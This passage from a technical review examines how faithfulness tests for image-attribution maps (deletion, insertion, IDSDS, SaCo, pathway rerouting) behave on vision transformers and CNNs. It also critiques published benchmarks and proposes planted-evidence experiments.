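A classifier normally trains on complete photographs. When a deletion test covers half of one, the class probability may fall because the evidence is gone or because the model hasn't trained on such images. Covering pixels can also add evidence, as when ViT-CX blacked out a goldfish and left a goldfish-shaped hole. ROAR, an earlier test, retrains the model after each round of deletion so that it has trained on images with holes. But it then scores each attribution method on a different model, and the shapes of the holes can still reveal the class.

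Hesse and colleagues avoid both problems by removing much less. They divide the image into 16 squares and remove one at a time. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the rank correlation between the total attribution in each square and the drop in the class score when that square is removed. Before the test, they fine-tune the model on a mix of ordinary images and images missing one random square. The choice of square doesn't depend on the image, so the hole can't reveal the class, and the same fine-tuned model can be used to test every attribution method.

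The fine-tuning gives a rough idea of how much unfamiliarity matters. Hesse and colleagues measured accuracy after removing the most damaging square from each image:

| Model | Complete image | Square removed | Complete image, fine-tuned | Square removed, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4% | 57.9% | 82.7% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.9% | 76.9% | 54.0% |

With fine-tuning, the loss on ViT-B/16 shrinks from 23.5 to 18.2 points, so a little under a quarter of it may have come from unfamiliarity. On ResNet-50 the share is about a third. These shares may overstate the effect of unfamiliarity, because fine-tuning may also teach a model to use more of the image. They were also measured with only a sixteenth of the image removed, while insertion and deletion include the case where the whole image is removed.

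A model's unfamiliarity with images that have parts deleted can change which method scores higher. On the original ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 on the single-deletion test and integrated gradients with a random-noise baseline scored 0.261. After fine-tuning, Grad-CAM scored 0.236 and integrated gradients scored 0.255. The rankings of all the methods before and after fine-tuning still had a correlation of 0.89, so the test on the original model was useful, though imperfect.

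### The fill

The fill affects a score by changing how strange the image looks and how much evidence remains. A blurred canvas still has the colours and rough shapes of the photograph, so insertion starts from a higher probability. Zhang and McMillan made and scored maps with two fills on 500 images, using VGG16, a convolutional network. Changing the fill from a constant colour to blur raised one method's insertion score from 0.487 to 0.628 and another's from 0.682 to 0.888. The order of the two methods stayed the same, but each score changed by more than most of the gaps between methods in published tables.

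For ViTs, the fill can also change how the methods rank, as it did for integrated gradients in the tests of Englebert and colleagues. The ranking changed much less when Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 separately for each fill. The ranking with the mean colour correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random values and at 0.96 with the one for blur. The rankings were probably this stable partly because the model had been fine-tuned on each fill, though removing only one square at a time may also have helped.

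Dropping tokens, as TIS does to make its maps, could also test the scores without filling in the removed patches, provided the model was trained on incomplete sequences.

### Random maps can score well

A map of random numbers contains no information about the model, so a good test should give it a poor score. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, found that four common removal tests often failed to do this. On some of them a random map did better than Transformer Attribution. (Wu also led the work on TokenTM, but this comparison leaves that method out.)

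One of their examples is a photograph of a linnet, a small bird. Removing the top 30% of pixels lowered ViT-B's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by Transformer Attribution, by raw attention or at random.

The size of the removed pieces may explain this. The random map gives every pixel its own score, so removing 30% of the pixels deletes about 77 of the 256 in every patch. With a patch-based map, removing 30% deletes roughly 59 of the 196 patches and leaves the others almost untouched. Damaging every patch could easily hurt a ViT more than deleting some of them, whichever patches contained the evidence.

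Integrated gradients also scatters its scores over single pixels, and its results fit this explanation. It was the best method on the three tests that remove the highest-scoring pixels first and the worst on the test that removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. Removing pixels in an order that damages the whole image quickly would produce both results. Removal tests should therefore use pieces of the same size for every method, and the random map should have one score per patch.

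### Order, size and sign

Insertion and deletion use only the order of the scores, not their size. Magnitude aligned scoring addresses this, as does the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), which Wu and colleagues propose.

SaCo sorts the pixels by score and divides them into $K$ groups of equal size, usually ten. It replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value and restores it before moving to the next. Let $s_i$ be the total attribution in group $i$ and $d_i$ the drop in the class probability when that group is missing. SaCo then compares every pair of groups:

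$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Group 1 has the highest scores, so $s_i$ is never smaller than $s_j$ in these pairs. A pair counts in the map's favour if the group with more attribution also causes the larger drop, and against it otherwise. Pairs with a larger difference in attribution count for more. The result lies between −1 and 1.

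Suppose removing three groups lowers the probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. A map that gives them scores of 6, 3 and 1 has the second and third in the wrong order, so its SaCo is (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A map that gives them 5, 4.5 and 0.5 has the same two groups in the wrong order, but the gap between their scores is 4 instead of 2, so its SaCo is (0.5 + 4.5 − 4)/9 = 0.11. Insertion and deletion would give the two maps identical scores.

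SaCo uses the sizes of the attributions but only the order of the drops, so it can't test whether a score twice as large goes with an effect twice as large. Adding a constant to every pixel's score also leaves SaCo unchanged, because the groups are equal in size and the constant cancels. SaCo removes one group at a time, which is a problem when an image contains more evidence than the model needs, because no single removal may change the probability much. Tiny differences then determine which drop in each pair counts as larger.

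Wu and colleagues report these averages over three ViTs on ImageNet:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT, another method for transformers | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
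| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Random maps scored close to zero on all three datasets. This is useful, but it follows from the formula, since a random map gets each pair right about half the time. It doesn't prove that SaCo ranks the better maps correctly. The ranking also depends on the number of groups. ATTCAT is far behind Transformer Attribution with five groups and clearly ahead with twenty.

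The generic method beats Transformer Attribution in every column, which is further evidence that the LRP step adds little. Adding gradients helps more than combining layers. Adding them to the last layer's attention raises SaCo from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining all the layers without gradients raises it only to 0.245.

Neither the order nor the size of the scores shows whether a patch raised or lowered the class probability. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the sign of a feature's score matches the direction of its effect. It is a violation if, for example, a patch has a positive score but removing it raises the class probability from 0.6 to 0.7. The test is awkward for Transformer Attribution and MDA because their maps have no negative scores. The GradSkip paper's results on this test, including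 those for MUTEX, are doubtful.

### High scores by another route

Even a large and correct change in the output may arise in an unusual way. In what Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting, a partly covered image produces the right class through internal features that the model didn't use for the complete photograph.

They demonstrate it with a search method called Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO). EQO creates five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image, and uses gradients to adjust every pixel of each mask to raise the class score. It averages the five masks to produce the attribution map. On DeiT-Small, EQO reached an insertion score of 0.844, compared with 0.488 for Transformer Attribution.

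Zhang and McMillan then ran EQO on a completely black image, once for each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the model didn't already predict for it. In 99.5% of these runs, DeiT-Small ended up predicting the requested class. The masks blend the black image with the mean colour, so EQO could combine the two colours into a pattern that the model recognised as the class, although the original image contained no evidence for it.

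The filtered version of EQO blocks any adjustment that would move the internal activations further from their values for the complete image. It reached the requested class in only 0.1% of runs.

A second test looks for rerouting in real photographs. It first finds the parts of the network that support the normal prediction, disables them, and repeats the insertion test. The ratio of the new score to the old one, called $\rho$, should be low if the map depends on those parts. On ResNet-50, $\rho$ was 0.82 for unfiltered EQO and between 0.33 and 0.46 for all the other methods. On DeiT-Small, where the test hides patch tokens instead of channels, the difference mostly disappears:

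| Method on DeiT-Small | Insertion | Deletion | Similarity to normal activations | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 0.488 | 0.171 | 0.860 | 0.364 |
| AttnLRP | 0.518 | 0.061 | 0.861 | 0.467 |
| SLOC, a method based on completeness | 0.596 | 0.175 | 0.858 | 0.462 |
| EQO, filtered | 0.609 | 0.165 | 0.918 | 0.397 |
| EQO, unfiltered | 0.844 | 0.184 | 0.826 | 0.453 |

AttnLRP and SLOC both have a higher $\rho$ than unfiltered EQO. The evidence for rerouting in ViTs therefore comes mainly from the black image, with some from the activations. Filtered EQO has the most normal activations, but its filter acts on those activations, so that result is not independent evidence.

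Scoring MDA with the tests it optimises is circular, and these findings raise a further problem. Like EQO, MDA searches for a high insertion score, and a high score found this way can't by itself establish that the map reflects the model's usual computation. But Zhang and McMillan didn't test MDA, and it has much less freedom than EQO. MDA orders 196 whole patches on ViT-B/16, while EQO adjusts 50,176 pixels in each of five masks. MDA also optimises deletion, on which unfiltered EQO does poorly.

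The black-image test wouldn't reveal much about MDA, which fills with black or with a blurred copy of the image. If the image is black, both fills are black too, so no order of patches could create a pattern. Measuring $\rho$ on photographs would be more useful, ideally with a version that separates the methods better on ViTs. The filtered EQO beats Transformer Attribution on both insertion and deletion without the black-image failure, so searching isn't the problem in itself.

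### What the outside benchmarks cover

The conflicting tables in the papers that introduced the methods make outside tests especially valuable, but these tests cover very few of the five methods:

| Study | Which of the five it tests |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Transformer Attribution |
| Zhang and McMillan | Transformer Attribution |
| Hesse and colleagues | Transformer Attribution |
| Stassin and colleagues | Transformer Attribution, TAM |
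| Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) | Transformer Attribution |
| Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) | None |

None of them tests ViT-CX, MUTEX or MDA. Stassin and colleagues describe ViT-CX but couldn't run it, because its code wasn't available at the time.

In Hesse and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/16, Transformer Attribution tied for the best IDSDS with integrated gradients from a random-noise baseline, and rollout ranked in the middle. This is good evidence for Transformer Attribution because the test accounts for the problem of unfamiliar images and comes from researchers who didn't develop the method. But all the methods did worse on ViT-B/16 than on the convolutional networks, and even on ResNet-50 the best score was only about 0.25.

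Stassin and colleagues ran fourteen tests on 2,000 images and found agreement between only two of them, both of which measure how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Transformer Attribution was the second most stable method on these two tests but the second least stable on a third stability test.

Part of the disagreement among their faithfulness tests may come from an error. Their pixel-flipping test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures the area under the probability curve. A faithful map should make the probability fall quickly, which gives a low area, but they describe a high area as better. They also report that a random map did badly on every faithfulness test. If they ranked the maps on pixel flipping as they describe, the random map had a low area and should have counted as one of the best, which would agree with Wu and colleagues.

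In *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, Komorowski and colleagues trained a ViT to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other infections and healthy lungs. They compared Transformer Attribution with rollout and LIME on 300 images. To test faithfulness, they covered random sets of pixels and correlated the change in the model's output with the attribution of those pixels. Transformer Attribution scored 0.16, rollout 0.10 and LIME 0.07.

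The comparison probably overrates rollout. Rollout's map doesn't depend on the class, so Komorowski and colleagues took the absolute value of each of its correlations, which gives even a useless map a positive average. If a useless map's correlations varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.13, their absolute values would have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the same as rollout's.

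Transformer Attribution scored only 0.07 for COVID-19, compared with 0.22 for healthy lungs and 0.20 for other infections. Its scores also varied widely between images, so a good average doesn't mean an individual map is reliable.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar et al., 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight models, from ResNet-50 to recent transformers with very different kinds of attention. No method was best overall. The methods' pointing-game rankings had an average correlation of only 0.35 between models, so a method's rank on one model is a poor guide to its rank on another. An item in Computer Vision News (2023) gives the same warning about FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial bird images.

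Grad-CAM was fast and good at locating objects. It took about 27 milliseconds per map and scored 0.93 in the pointing game on ViT-B/16, against 0.83 for AttnLRP and 0.64 for rollout. The exception was EfficientViT, which uses linear attention instead of softmax attention. Grad-CAM's score fell to 0.70 on the smaller version and 0.55 on the larger one. Chefer and colleagues had found Grad-CAM weak on ViT-B/16, but they applied it to attention weights, while Nishankar and colleagues applied it to the patch tokens before the last attention step.

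Nishankar and colleagues also used the X-ray study's faithfulness correlation with different settings and found no consistent differences between methods across the models. The X-ray result is therefore weaker support for Transformer Attribution than the IDSDS result.

Some of the scores may come from fewer than the stated 1,000 images. All 33 pointing-game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and the smaller EfficientViT are multiples of 0.02, such as 0.86 or 0.92, as they would be with 50 images. This pattern would be very unlikely with 1,000 images, so small differences in score on those three models are best ignored.

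### Finding the object is a different task

A map can score well on localisation while using little information about the model. In the images that Nishankar and colleagues used, the box around the object covers 59% of the picture on average, so a random point scores about 0.6 in the pointing game, and Rollout does barely better at 0.64. A map that always peaked in the centre of the picture would probably do well, because the boxes are usually large and central.

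A stricter test measures the share of the attribution that falls inside the exact outline of the object. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game on Swin-B, but only 0.51 of its attribution fell inside the outline. No method exceeded 0.60 on any model, while a random map would score 0.18.

A map that scores low on this stricter test could still be correct, since a model may rely on the background, like the classifier that recognised cars partly by the road. Stassin and colleagues left localisation out of their study for this reason and because of the cost of labelling. The same problem could be serious in medicine. If a model identified a disease from a mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays, a map that highlighted the lungs would look convincing to a radiologist and hide the fault.

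Localisation is useful for outlining objects. It can also support a claim of faithfulness if other evidence shows that the model relies on the object.

### Models with known evidence

The dispute would be much easier to settle with models whose evidence researchers know in advance. BagNet is close to such a model. It is a convolutional network that classifies small regions and combines the results, so its design shows the evidence from each region. Its own maps had an IDSDS of 0.797, over three times the best score for a standard ResNet-50. This also suggests that the test works, since it should give such a model a high score.

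FunnyBirds offers another kind of control, with artificial birds made of separate parts, such as beaks and wings, that researchers can remove cleanly. But a model might learn to rely on the beak alone, so researchers can't tell which parts it uses just from knowing which parts distinguish the classes.

An experiment for the five methods could plant the evidence, as Zhou and Shah did with text. Researchers would give photographs random labels, add a small mark that reveals each label, and train a ViT-B/16 on them. On new photographs, only the mark could help. Moving the mark or swapping it for another would confirm that the model used it. Several versions would test different weaknesses:

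- a mark in the background, which a map that simply finds objects would miss
- two marks that reveal the label only together, which could mislead MDA's greedy search
- a mark that counts against the class, which requires negative scores
- two marks that are each enough alone

The researchers could also run insertion, deletion, SaCo and IDSDS on the same maps and check which of these tests rank the methods in the same order as their success at finding the marks. Simple marks may be easier to find than the evidence in ordinary photographs, so a method that found them could still fail on real images, but one that missed them would be hard to trust.

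The version with two sufficient marks has no single correct attribution map, so a fair scoring rule would have to count any map that highlights both marks as correct, however it divides the credit between them.
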